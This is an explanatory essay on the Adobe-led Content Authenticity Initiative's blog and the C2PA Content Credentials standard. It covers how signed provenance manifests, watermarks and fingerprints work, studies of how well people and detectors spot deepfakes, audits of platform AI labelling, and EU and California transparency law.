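# The Content Authenticity Initiative blog and its case for Content Credentials

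## Who publishes the blog and what standard it promotes

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a membership community that Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, founded in 2019 and still leads. Its blog is about provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a photograph, video, sound recording or document. The CAI wants each file to carry this history in a signed record called a Content Credential. The blog's writers argue that wide use of these records is one of the main answers to deepfakes and other deceptive AI-generated media.

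The blog gathers otherwise scattered news for people trying to keep up with AI-generated media, including which cameras and phones now sign their pictures, which AI tools mark their output, and which platforms show the marks to users. Its writers are helping to build the system, so they know it well but also have an interest in its success. Adobe employees run the CAI, and Adobe's products write Content Credentials. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the CAI's review of the previous year, lists the launch of an Adobe product for large organisations among that year's advances.

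### From Adobe's project to an industry standard

Adobe announced the CAI on 4 November 2019 at its MAX conference, together with The New York Times Company and Twitter. In *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019), Adobe said it aimed for an industry standard for "digital content attribution", so that creators could identify themselves and show how far they had modified their work. The announcement does not mention AI or deepfakes. The CAI was discussing both by August 2020, when it published a white paper on its proposed design. Andy Parsons, the Adobe employee who directed the CAI, introduced the paper on the blog in *CAI Achieves Milestone*. He wrote that most effort so far had gone into using AI to detect fakes, and that the public also needed an open way to learn who made a picture and what had happened to it since.

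Three of the white paper's eleven authors worked at Adobe. The others came from the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft, The New York Times, Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, the image-verification company Truepic and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. In its own assessment, WITNESS liked that the design let people leave their identity off their footage and redact compromising details. But WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* also pointed out that nobody had yet settled who would govern the list of trusted signing authorities.

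A new organisation then took over writing the standard. Adobe, the chip designer Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021, and it presented its first specification in January 2022 (C2PA, 2022). Under its charter, the specifications were to draw on the work of the CAI and the Project Origin Alliance, a parallel effort concerned with news. The standard had reached version 2.3 by February 2026. A year earlier, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) had described the specification as on a fast track to becoming an international standard, ISO 22144.

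People often confuse the CAI with the C2PA. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains the difference in its answers for publishers: "C2PA writes the standard, CAI promotes it and builds tools for it" (IPTC (2026)). The tools are free, open-source software for creating, checking and displaying credentials. Even Adobe is inconsistent about the two bodies' roles. An article by Adobe Research (2026) credits the C2PA with developing the standard, but several paragraphs later says it was "established by the CAI".

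Twitter was one of the CAI's two launch partners. The C2PA (2021) announced on 13 May that the company was joining its steering committee. In *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee*, Parsons praised Twitter as a trailblazer and an essential co-author of the white paper, though the paper lists only one Twitter employee among its contributors. Twitter then left the CAI after Elon Musk bought the company, according to IP CloseUp's *TikTok and Google Join Adobe-led Initiative* (2024), which attributes the report to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Some time after Twitter became X, Adobe told ABC's Good Morning America that no social media platform had so far joined the CAI. This was wrong, because Twitter had helped launch it, but the statement makes sense if Twitter was no longer a member. When Google joined the steering committee in February 2024, the C2PA named seven other members, and Twitter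 was not among them. The C2PA's current membership list does include an entry in the lowest tier that reads only "X", which could be the social media company or another firm.

### How a Content Credential works

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. With the image, the camera writes a manifest, the block of signed data that makes up the Content Credential. The manifest holds a set of statements called assertions. There are 20 standard kinds, and makers can define their own (C2PA, 2025). Many are optional, such as the time of capture or the caption. Two are compulsory, and one of these lists the actions performed on the file, which for a new photograph is just "created".

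The other required assertion ties the manifest to this particular image. The camera computes a hash, a short string derived from the file's bytes. Repeating the computation on the same bytes gives the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a different one. The C2PA calls this a hard binding. Without it, a forger could move the manifest from the flood picture to another image.

Next the camera gathers the assertions into a structure called the claim and signs it with a secret key. A signing certificate accompanies the signature and ties it to a named company, product or device. These certificates use X.509, the same format as the certificates that let a browser confirm which website it has reached. The certificate authority that issues a C2PA certificate also records a security level in it, based partly on how well the product protects its key.

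Under the current rules, the signer of a manifest is always a tool, so the signature on the flood picture identifies the camera, not the photographer or the newspaper. A newspaper that wants its name in the record has to add a separate identity assertion and sign it with its own certificate. A companion body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, sets the rules for these assertions. IPTC recommends this method to publishers and keeps a list of verified news publishers that software can use to check the newspaper's certificate.

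Now a reader comes across the picture and opens it in a validator, software that reads Content Credentials. The validator:

1. recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest;
2. checks that the signature matches the claim and the certificate;
3. checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the C2PA's trust list, and that nobody had revoked it when the camera signed.

A failure at the first step means that the file has changed since signing. A failure at the third may mean only that the C2PA has not approved the signer, even though the record is intact. A manifest with no trusted time stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires, so the camera or later software should obtain a stamp from an outside time-stamping service before then.

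In 2020, WITNESS found that the trust list was undefined. The C2PA made the list an official part of the standard in January 2024, with version 2.0, and now maintains it through a conformance programme. In this programme, certificate authorities and the makers of signing and validating products sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet the requirements.

Back at the newspaper, a picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. This changes the bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches. If the editing software supports the standard, it writes a new manifest with a new hash, lists both edits as actions, and signs the manifest with its own certificate. The new manifest refers to the camera's original as an "ingredient", in this case a parent, and records whether the original passed validation when the editor opened it. A viewer can then follow the history backwards. The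 same mechanism covers composites, where each source image is a component, and AI-generated pictures, where the prompt can be an input.

The chain can have gaps. Somebody may edit the picture in a program that doesn't use the standard, or a website may drop the manifest when it processes an upload. A later tool can always attach a new credential, but it won't include the missing steps, so people have to trust whoever signed it. The CAI addresses lost manifests by pairing each manifest with a hidden watermark and a fingerprint, a combination it calls Durable Content Credentials.

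None of this tests whether the street was really flooded. The signature shows that a particular tool produced this record and that nobody has altered the record or the file since. The photographer might have staged the scene, or the caption might name the wrong town, and every check would still pass. The C2PA states that a credential carries no judgement about whether the provenance data are "true". Validators read what the signer put in the credential and do not look for signs of AI in the picture. A wholly synthetic image can therefore carry a valid credential, and many do, because OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to their AI-generated content.

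### Who belongs, and who decides

CAI membership is free and open to anyone, including individuals, under the terms in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Membership*. New members accept a code of conduct and allow the CAI to use their name and logo to identify them as members. In return, they get early access to CAI materials and can attend quarterly meetings. The terms don't require members to sign files or show credentials to anyone. By the start of 2026, the CAI counted more than 6,000 members. They include many news organisations, the camera makers Leica, Nikon, Fujifilm, Canon and Panasonic, and TikTok, which joined both the CAI and the C2PA in May 2024.

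A C2PA slide deck for prospective members (2025) describes three tiers of membership: a steering committee that is by invitation only, general membership by application, and an open contributor level. IPTC put the number of members outside the steering committee at over 400 in July 2026. The C2PA's *Membership* lists news organizations such as the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse and the Japanese broadcaster NHK, technology companies such as Canon, Nikon, Samsung and Qualcomm, and AI companies such as ElevenLabs, Runway and Synthesia. Civil society has a small presence, with WITNESS as a general member and the Partnership on AI as a contributor.

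Eleven organisations sat on the steering committee in late November 2026: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. TikTok, the newest, moved up from general membership in July (C2PA, 2026). Four of the six founders remain. Arm is now a general member, and Intel, which was still on the committee when Meta joined in September 2024, is a contributor. The New York Times, the CAI's other launch partner, is also a contributor. The balance has shifted towards companies that run large platforms or build generative AI, and the BBC is the only news organisation left on the committee. The advantage is that these companies can show credentials to billions of people if they choose to. But they also have a large say in the requirements of a standard that is supposed to make their own products more transparent.

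### What the blog prints

The blog publishes a long review once a year. The one from New Year 2026 covers Google's Pixel 10 phone, a Sony video camera that signs footage as it records, and the launch of the C2PA's conformance programme. The blog also reviews progress at membership milestones. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* (2025) reports another thousand members in eight months and then goes through the first half of the year product by product. Shorter posts announce prominent new members, as *A step closer to social media consumers* did for TikTok in 2024. These posts are useful for dates and product names, but they read more like a company newsletter than the rest of the blog does and rarely mention disappointments.

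The blog also publishes technical explainers. An early example is Parsons's August 2020 post on the white paper, and the standard still uses its two central terms, assertions and claims. Teaching material for developers is now in a separate online course, which the CAI launched in 2025 with Pixelstream, a company that offers a signing service. The C2PA has its own blog, which is easy to confuse with the CAI's. A July 2026 post there, *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials*, introduces a white paper on labelling AI-generated media.

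The Content Authenticity Initiative's event report *Gathering the ecosystem* describes an evening in New York on 2 June 2026 for about a hundred founders, journalists, artists and developers. Its author works for the CAI at Adobe and was previously a photo editor at National Geographic, Newsweek and TIME. Coleen Jose, a senior product marketing manager at Adobe, hosted the evening, and Parsons, now Global Director of Content Authenticity at Adobe, sat on the panel.

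The best-known outside writer on the blog is Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in digital forensics, the detection of manipulated media. Farid co-wrote the white paper, became an adviser to the CAI in June 2023 and wrote a column called "This Month in Generative AI". In the May instalment, Farid (2024) urged readers to combine technology with common sense and reported that images with sharks in them are almost always fake. Farid is more independent of Adobe than the staff writers are, but has a different commercial stake as co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal Labs, a company that protects organisations against manipulated and synthetic media.

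The monthly column seems to have stopped after February 2025, but Farid kept writing for the blog in another form. On 28 April 2025, the Content Authenticity Initiative (2025) used its Bluesky account to promote his conversation with Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security. In the introduction to that interview, *Generative AI and National Security*, Farid called it the start of a series that would run over "the next few months".

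## The blog's case for Content Credentials

The blog's writers claim that viewers and detection software cannot keep up with synthetic media. They conclude that honest creators should prove where their own work came from, so that less depends on catching every fake. They argue that this will become normal only if cameras, editing software and platforms all use the same open standard.

### Why not rely on detection?

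Farid's columns supply most of the blog's evidence that people struggle to spot fakes. In June 2024, he reported a pilot study with two Lancaster University researchers in which 20 participants judged faces one at a time as real or synthetic. They were right 62% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. They did about equally well on fakes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, and on fakes from the diffusion models behind newer tools such as Midjourney. In an earlier study, 315 people were right only 48.2% of the time on a mix of real and GAN faces.

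The sample was only twenty people, one of whom scored 85%. Farid also noted that each picture showed a single face from the neck up, and that a more complex scene was more likely to contain a mistake that a careful viewer would catch. Results since then have depended heavily on the pictures and the people. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 users judge images chosen to be difficult, and they averaged 54%. But Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report 85% for 1,667 adults who judged real portraits and AI versions made in July 2025. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. AI-generated voices seem harder to identify. In *Generative AI*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's review of 2024, Farid reported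 that listeners recognised short AI-generated recordings as AI only 60% of the time.

So plenty of people get fooled, though a young adult looking carefully at a portrait does much better than the pilot would suggest.

Farid, who has spent about 25 years building forensic software, explains in *From the darkroom to generative AI* that finding no signs of manipulation doesn't prove a picture is real, because a flawless fake would have none. Forensic techniques also go out of date as generators improve. One reason, according to the ACLU of Florida, is that a forger can probably use any tool that recognises the marks of a fake to erase those marks.

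Edits made on phones are also hard to detect. For the December 2024 column, Farid took photographs with Google's Pixel 9, selected part of each one and typed requests such as "add a monster". General-purpose detectors struggle with the results because most of the picture is still a genuine photograph. The camera app makes the change itself, so some of the usual traces of editing software are missing too. Farid found an artefact that gave the edits away, but kept the method secret, hoping it would stay useful for longer. By July 2026, he said deepfakes evaded tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

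Other detectors have done well in tests. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews published results in which specialised software was 83% to 100% accurate on still images, although accuracy tends to drop on pictures from unfamiliar generators. General-purpose AI models have also improved quickly. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 92.8% accurate on the same portraits that people had judged, better than adults in their twenties. It still missed about 13% of the AI portraits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught all of them but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI.

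I think of these false alarms as a better argument for provenance than the claim that nobody can spot a fake.

 A photographer whose genuine picture fails such a test needs some way to answer, and a better detector only makes that situation rarer.

### Proof from the honest maker

Farid makes the blog's fullest case for marking media at the source in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*. After-the-fact analysis works on almost any picture, but some of it needs a person, for example to match points on an object with points on its shadow. Nobody can do that for the billions of files uploaded every day, but software can read an existing mark quickly and at that scale. Farid's simplest example of a mark is to make the colour value of every tenth pixel an even number. No viewer would notice, and the pattern is unlikely to occur naturally. Resizing the picture would destroy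 it, so practical watermarks are more elaborate.

Provenance can also help when a picture has not been altered. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024), the journal paper behind Durable Content Credentials, cites human rights organisations that found that most visual misinformation consists of unaltered pictures with a false story attached. If someone presents an old photograph of a flood as today's, a forensic tool will correctly find no manipulation. A signed capture date could expose the deception, if the camera recorded one.

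Before generative AI, photojournalists could usually end accusations of fakery by showing the original files, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's blog post *4,000 members*. A credential would let any viewer make a similar check without contacting the photographer.

Content Credentials work only if makers have hardware or software that adds them, platforms respect them, and browsers display them. In its New Year 2026 review, the Content Authenticity Initiative argues that only an open specification with open-source tools could bring so many parties together, even though agreeing on one takes longer than developing a product. A photograph may pass through a Nikon camera, Adobe software and TikTok's servers, so a format that only one of those companies could read would be unusable once the file reached another. But companies can still choose to ignore an open standard.

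Farid raised this problem in September 2024, in a column about AI images that falsely showed Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump. He warned that "it takes only one player in this field" to threaten the CAI's work, and gave the example of X, whose new image generator had few limits on what users could make. His complaint was about the content X allowed, but the same reasoning applies to provenance. If every popular generator except one attaches credentials, people who want to deceive can use that one.

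Farid still sees a role for detection. When the column reappeared in October 2025, he listed four defences against deepfake fraud: Content Credentials, forensic analysis, regulation and commercial detection services, including the one his own company sells. Detection belongs on the list despite his financial interest, because a fraudster on a video call won't provide a credential.

### How Durable Content Credentials work

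Critics of the standard objected that signed data is easy to lose and that watermarks alone are not enough. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* accepts both criticisms and proposes combining three techniques, each meant to make up for the weaknesses of the others.

| Technique | What it adds | Weakness the CAI admits |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Holds the full history and reveals tampering | People or platforms can remove it, deliberately or by accident |
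| Watermark | Can survive screenshots and re-recording | Holds very little data, and attackers can remove or fake it |
| Fingerprint | Puts nothing in the file, so there is nothing to remove | Gives only approximate matches |

The software first adds the watermark, which contains a short identifier and indicates where to find the manifest online. Next it computes a fingerprint of the picture. It puts the identifier and the fingerprint into the manifest, alongside the record of how the picture was made, and signs the manifest. Finally it embeds the manifest in the file and stores a copy remotely. The watermark has to come before the signature because it changes the pixels, which would break the hash in a finished manifest.

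A watermark is far too small to hold the manifest itself. Collomosse and Parsons describe a version of TrustMark, Adobe's open-source watermark, that holds 100 bits, 28 of which go to correcting errors. The other 72 allow 2^72 different identifiers, or nearly five sextillion, but could not hold even a short caption.

Suppose that the newspaper from the earlier example publishes its flood picture with a durable credential. A reader shares it on a platform that shrinks the image and strips the manifest. Somebody else then sees the copy in a browser with an extension that can recover credentials. The extension:

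1. reads the identifier in the watermark;
2. uses the identifier to find the stored manifest;
3. computes a fingerprint of the copy and compares it with the one in the manifest;
4. verifies the signature on the manifest.

If everything matches, the extension displays the newspaper's record next to the picture. It can't compare hashes, because shrinking the image changed its bytes. Collomosse and Parsons therefore trained their fingerprinting system to tolerate changes such as resizing but react to edits that alter what a picture shows.

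The fingerprint check also protects against a forger who copies the watermark from the flood picture into an AI-generated one. The identifier would lead to the newspaper's genuine manifest, but its fingerprint would not match the fake. The forger cannot replace the fingerprint without invalidating the signature.

Fingerprints alone could in principle be enough to recover a picture's missing manifest, but a browser would then have to run a search for every picture that arrived without one. Collomosse and Parsons reject this as impractical at scale and bad for privacy. A watermark lets the browser identify which pictures are worth looking up.

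The system works better against careless platforms than against determined attackers. The Content Authenticity Initiative overstates the result when it calls it "permanent, immutable provenance". Collomosse and Parsons themselves cite research showing that attackers can strip invisible watermarks. Once the manifest and the watermark are both gone, the browser has no signal that a stored record exists. A recovered record also gives less certainty than an intact one, because it is linked to the picture only by an approximate match.

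Another complication is that companies use different watermarks. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* explains a solution that Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc have demonstrated. A second watermark, readable with open-source code, identifies which company's technology the browser needs to read the first, so one extension can recover credentials from either company.

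The CAI makes an exception for photojournalists who put privacy first and want nothing about their pictures on a server or blockchain. They and their publishers would instead keep the original credential attached from camera to publication. This is a reasonable choice, but if a platform later strips the credential from the picture, there is no stored manifest to recover.

### Credit for artists, AI training and regulation

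The blog also promotes credentials to people who have no particular interest in deepfakes. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, the first benefits for artists are recognition for their work and a way to ask AI developers not to train on it. The latter is only a request, so its value depends on whether developers honour it. Collomosse and Parsons also suggest paying artists. They propose using fingerprints to match an AI-generated image with the training images most responsible for it, so that the owners of those images can receive a share.

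These uses support the wider argument more than the blog acknowledges. An illustrator who wants credit has a reason to sign pictures now, even if few other people sign theirs.

The Content Authenticity Initiative says that disclosure rules sped up adoption in 2025 but that "regulation did not create this mission". Adobe's 2019 announcement, which did not mention AI, supports this. Law could matter more from now on. According to ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50*, California will forbid large platforms to knowingly strip provenance data starting on 1 January 2027, and requirements for capture devices will follow in 2028.

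### The comparison with secure web connections

The Content Authenticity Initiative concedes that credentials are not a "silver bullet" for deepfakes. They would have to be present across devices and platforms, and people would have to learn to look for and interpret them. It nevertheless predicts that people will come to expect durable credentials as they expect secure connections in web browsers, and that content without provenance will become the exception.

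This comparison is flawed because nearly all legitimate websites are now secure, while most honest photographs carry no credential. A browser can therefore warn about every insecure site, but a similar warning on unsigned pictures would mostly affect honest people. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain't Gonna Stop Deepfakes* adds that browsers enforce a yes-or-no test. Platforms could copy this only by refusing to show unsigned media, which would favour institutions and put everyone else under suspicion. Payment-card rules also forced many websites to secure their connections, but individual creators face no comparable pressure.

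Goedecke notes in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that the image-analysis service FotoForensics finds credentials in roughly 600 of the 900,000 pictures it processes each year, and that almost all of those 600 are AI-generated. Its users don't submit a random sample of the web, but the proportion would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion that most pictures online have no credentials. Anyone can remove the credential from an AI-generated picture, which then looks like any other unsigned photograph. Goedecke expects the standard to work well eventually, once all cameras and phones sign by default and platforms keep the data. But Unmitigated Risk's *Challenges in Digital Content Authentication and the Persistent Battle Against Fakes* calls complete adoption unachievable.

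The CAI can reply that its comparison is a forecast, and that secure connections were once rare too. A better reply is that a valid credential is useful before everyone has one. A reader can check the newspaper's flood picture whether or not other newspapers sign theirs. If this newspaper signs everything it publishes, readers can also be suspicious of an unsigned picture that carries its logo. That works for known publishers that sign consistently, but it does little for an anonymous phone video of a breaking event, because readers don't know whether its source usually signs.

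### Support from government security agencies

*Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British partners, also points out that if someone always signs their media, other people will find it harder to pass off a fake as genuine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published the guidance on 30 January 2025. The agencies consider durable Content Credentials more comprehensive than signed metadata alone. They advise organisations to start preparing by preserving metadata in internal systems and storing original media securely, and suggest uses such as crime-scene photography, archives and satellite imagery.

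This support is less independent than it looks, because the agencies rely partly on the CAI blog. They cite two of Farid's columns there, including the June 2024 column with the 20-person pilot, for the statement that synthetic content is becoming "virtually indistinguishable" from real content. They also rely on CAI posts for their description of durable credentials.

The NSA and its partner agencies are more cautious than the blog. They stress that credentials are generally optional and do not establish whether content is true. A credential can help show who made something, and when, where and how, but not why. The agencies expect detection to remain necessary because some people will not disclose how they made their media. They also want education and legislation.

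They also warn against trusting media less just because it has no credential, since its maker may have left the information out for privacy or lacked the right equipment. But they expect that widespread adoption could make the public suspicious of unsigned media anyway. This complicates the comparison with secure web connections, because browser warnings work by teaching people to distrust the sites that trigger them. If credentials become that common, people will distrust a photographer who withholds one for safety as much as a forger who has removed one.

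## How far adoption has gone compared with what the blog reports

The blog mostly measures progress by membership and product launches. The CAI announced its thousandth member in 2023 (*Reaching Major Milestones with 1,000-Members, Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*). It had 4,000 members in late 2024, 5,000 eight months later and more than 6,000 by New Year 2026. In 2025 the blog also reported that Samsung and Google had released phones that support Content Credentials, and that Sony had announced the first camcorder to do so. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, had begun to preserve credentials, and the C2PA had opened its conformance programme.

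All of this concerns supply. To judge whether credentials help against deepfakes, a reader also needs to know how many files carry them and whether viewers can tell. Journalists gathered most of the evidence on both questions, and it is much less encouraging.

### What the member count measures

Joining the CAI is free and doesn't require members to sign any files. The 2023 post counted researchers, NGOs and creative professionals among the first thousand members, alongside technology companies and camera makers. Each counts as one member, whether it is Nikon or a photographer who signed up out of curiosity. The growth from 1,000 to 6,000 members is decent evidence that more people care about provenance, but almost no evidence of how much media carries a credential.

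In February 2026 the C2PA went further, saying in its announcement of version 2.3 of its standard that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials. It gave no list and no count of products. The figure is far too large to be the C2PA's own membership, but it matches the CAI's total from a few weeks earlier, which includes individuals and groups with nothing to deploy. Most likely, somebody took the number of CAI members and described them all as users. The claim is unsupported and probably wrong.

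The C2PA's public register of products that have passed its conformance programme would be a better measure, although it counts products rather than pictures. The Content Authenticity Initiative links to the register in its New Year 2026 review.

The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) called Samsung's Galaxy S25 the first smartphone range with native support for credentials, "to enhance transparency for content created and edited with generative AI". The reference to generative AI is an important limit. The phone added a credential only when somebody edited a picture with AI, as PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* points out, so ordinary photographs got none. Cloudflare's services reach about 20% of the web, according to the CAI, but Cloudflare preserves a credential only if the site owner or creator chooses to keep it. Its change could therefore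 affect at most 20% of the web, and the CAI doesn't say how many sites have turned the option on.

In mid-2025 PetaPixel, a photography news site, spent two weeks testing a Digimarc browser extension that displays credentials to readers. It found the extension mostly useless because hardly any published photographs had credentials. Camera makers told PetaPixel they were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. Google's Pixel 10 and the conformance programme came later, so the supply of signed photographs has probably grown since.

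PetaPixel also complained that the CAI had drifted from its original purpose of proving that photographs are real towards labelling AI-generated media. The complaint has some merit, but labelling is also where the platforms have made specific promises that journalists have been able to check.

### What happened when journalists uploaded AI media

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that the file contained a Content Credential with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", then posted it to eight large social platforms using the default settings. None kept the credential or gave users a way to read it. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, with a notice in the description that viewers had to click to see. The notice read "Altered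 or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

The test used one clip, posted once to each platform, so it can't show how often labels appear. Not all eight companies had promised to label it, either. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had made that commitment only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection to the standard. The loss of the credential on every platform is more serious, because a signed news video would also lose its proof of origin if platforms treated it the same way.

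Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test the same autumn, publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label media from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

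Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn, and Google had become more consistent about attaching credentials.

That is real progress in five months, though these were easy cases. Indicator used well-known generators and made no attempt to disguise the results.

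A label also gives viewers less information than a credential. A platform can read the signed data during an upload, add its own short notice and then discard the data. Viewers on LinkedIn therefore couldn't necessarily inspect the 67% of files that it labelled to see who had signed them.

Some platforms have changed their practice since March. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026), a guide for marketers, reports that YouTube made its AI labels more prominent during 2026 and began to label some undisclosed photorealistic AI content automatically, so its score may well be higher now. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December that Instagram has put more of the responsibility on the people who post. That could produce more labels, but a rule that relies on creators to disclose AI use is least effective with those who mean to deceive.

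### Why the labels go missing

Stripped metadata explains The Washington Post's result, but not why LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of Indicator's files and missed different ones. IPTC, whose vocabulary AI companies use to mark synthetic media, traced much of the difference to companies putting the mark in one place and platforms looking for it in another.

OpenAI and Google write "this is AI-generated" inside a signed C2PA manifest. Meta AI writes the same statement in ordinary IPTC photo metadata, which has no signature. The platforms differ in which of these they read:

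| Platform | C2PA manifest | Ordinary IPTC metadata | Generators it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Reads it | Ignores it | Meta AI |
| Pinterest | Reads OpenAI's version only | Reads it | Google |
| Instagram | Apparently ignores it | Reads it | OpenAI and Google |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognise two of the three generators, which would come to 67% if Indicator uploaded equal numbers from each generator. Pinterest fails on Google's files because Google and OpenAI use different versions of the C2PA standard, and Google's is more complex. Both companies sit on the C2PA's steering committee and followed the standard, but Pinterest, which supports it, could read OpenAI's files and not Google's. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the mark in both places.

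Meta also sits on the steering committee, yet Indicator found that its meta.ai tool apparently attached no Content Credentials and that its Instagram app apparently doesn't read other companies' credentials. Instagram recognised only some of Meta AI's own pictures. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected the result, which may partly explain the inconsistency.

The remaining cause is design. *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, Weatherbed's article for The Verge, describes the notices on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as barely visible labels or collapsed descriptions. Weatherbed had covered the CAI for three years but had never seen one while browsing TikTok or YouTube. One AI-generated TikTok video, which looked like security-camera footage of a man catching a falling baby, had almost two million views and no visible label. Thousands of commenters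 were arguing about whether it was real. To check such a clip for a credential, a viewer would have had to save it and upload it to a CAI or Adobe website, or install a browser extension.

More prominent labels cause problems of their own. Meta at first put "Made by AI" on images that carried an AI signal. Photographers objected because the label appeared on photographs they had only edited in Photoshop, which attaches credentials automatically. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info", which tells viewers very little, because a label of two or three words can't distinguish a small retouch from a wholly synthetic image the way a manifest can.

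Parsons told The Verge, "We're seeing meaningful progress across the industry in adopting Content Credentials." He added that companies were working together to make transparency more visible online. Weatherbed answered that after four years the progress was "all but invisible". Both can be right, since Parsons was mainly describing adoption by companies and Weatherbed was describing what users see. Parsons was franker with Indicator. He conceded that display on platforms was "inconsistent" and that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months, and the March audit confirmed this prediction except on Instagram.

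### What the blog leaves out

The Content Authenticity Initiative published its review of 2025 about two months after the first of these tests. The review covers product launches (including Adobe's own), a new specification for identity assertions, and its author's place on a TIME magazine list of AI innovators. It mentions no platform failures, and the closest it comes is a remark that "user experiences must continue to improve".

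The CAI knew about the problem. Parsons had discussed it with reporters, and the blog's posts on durable credentials had already acknowledged that stripping is common. Farid told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Someone who reads only the annual reviews and membership posts would miss this criticism.

This is evidence that the blog's reporting is selective, not that it is inaccurate. The phones and the camcorder exist, and nothing in the tests contradicts the launches. The review's claim that credentials are now "verified across platforms" is the hardest to defend, because none of the eight platforms in The Washington Post's test let users see one, though "platforms" might mean editing software and professional tools. The claim about 6,000 live applications is a worse error, but the C2PA made that claim on its own site.

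Adobe, which runs the CAI and sells products that create credentials, has a commercial reason to prefer good news. The post celebrating the thousandth member also promoted Firefly, Adobe's image generator, and said that every Firefly asset carried a credential. The 5,000-member post included Adobe's free app for attaching credentials, which Adobe plans to turn into a central place to manage credential preferences across its products. All of these become more useful as more companies adopt the standard. On its corporate blog, Adobe (2024) made the same pitch openly. It cited a finding that 93% of consumers think it important to know how content was made, and offered the work of the "Adobe-led" CAI as the solution.

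Commercial interest doesn't require bad faith. Companies seldom embarrass their partners in public, and several platforms that failed these tests belong to companies on the C2PA's steering committee.

### What the law now requires

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Legislators in Europe and California have begun to replace those commitments with legal duties, but they have put the duties on different companies.

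Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its second paragraph requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read. Its fourth requires deployers, the people and organisations that use such systems, to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray attributes this extension to the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in June.

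The accompanying code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and adds no new duties. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, companies that sign it may get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. The code also offers an optional EU icon for labelling deepfakes. It has one part for providers and one for deployers. These cover Meta as the maker of an image generator, but not Instagram as a platform where other people's images lose their marks. Article 50 should increase the number of marked files that reach the platforms, but it doesn't determine what the platforms do with them.

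California goes after that missing step. Its AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026 (the announcement from the office of its author, Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), is a day out). The platform duties come from an amendment, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), and start on 1 January 2027. They apply to social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Such a platform must:

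- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard;
- tell users "clearly and conspicuously" that the data exists and which AI system or device made the content;
- let users inspect the data, on the platform or through a download or link;
- not knowingly strip the data or its signature, as far as is technically feasible.

These duties closely match the causes of the failed tests. A platform that reads only one widely used format would probably fail to meet the first, and one that puts its notice inside a collapsed description would have trouble meeting the second. The terms "knowingly" and "technically feasible" leave much room for dispute. The law also can't help if someone removed a file's credential before uploading it.

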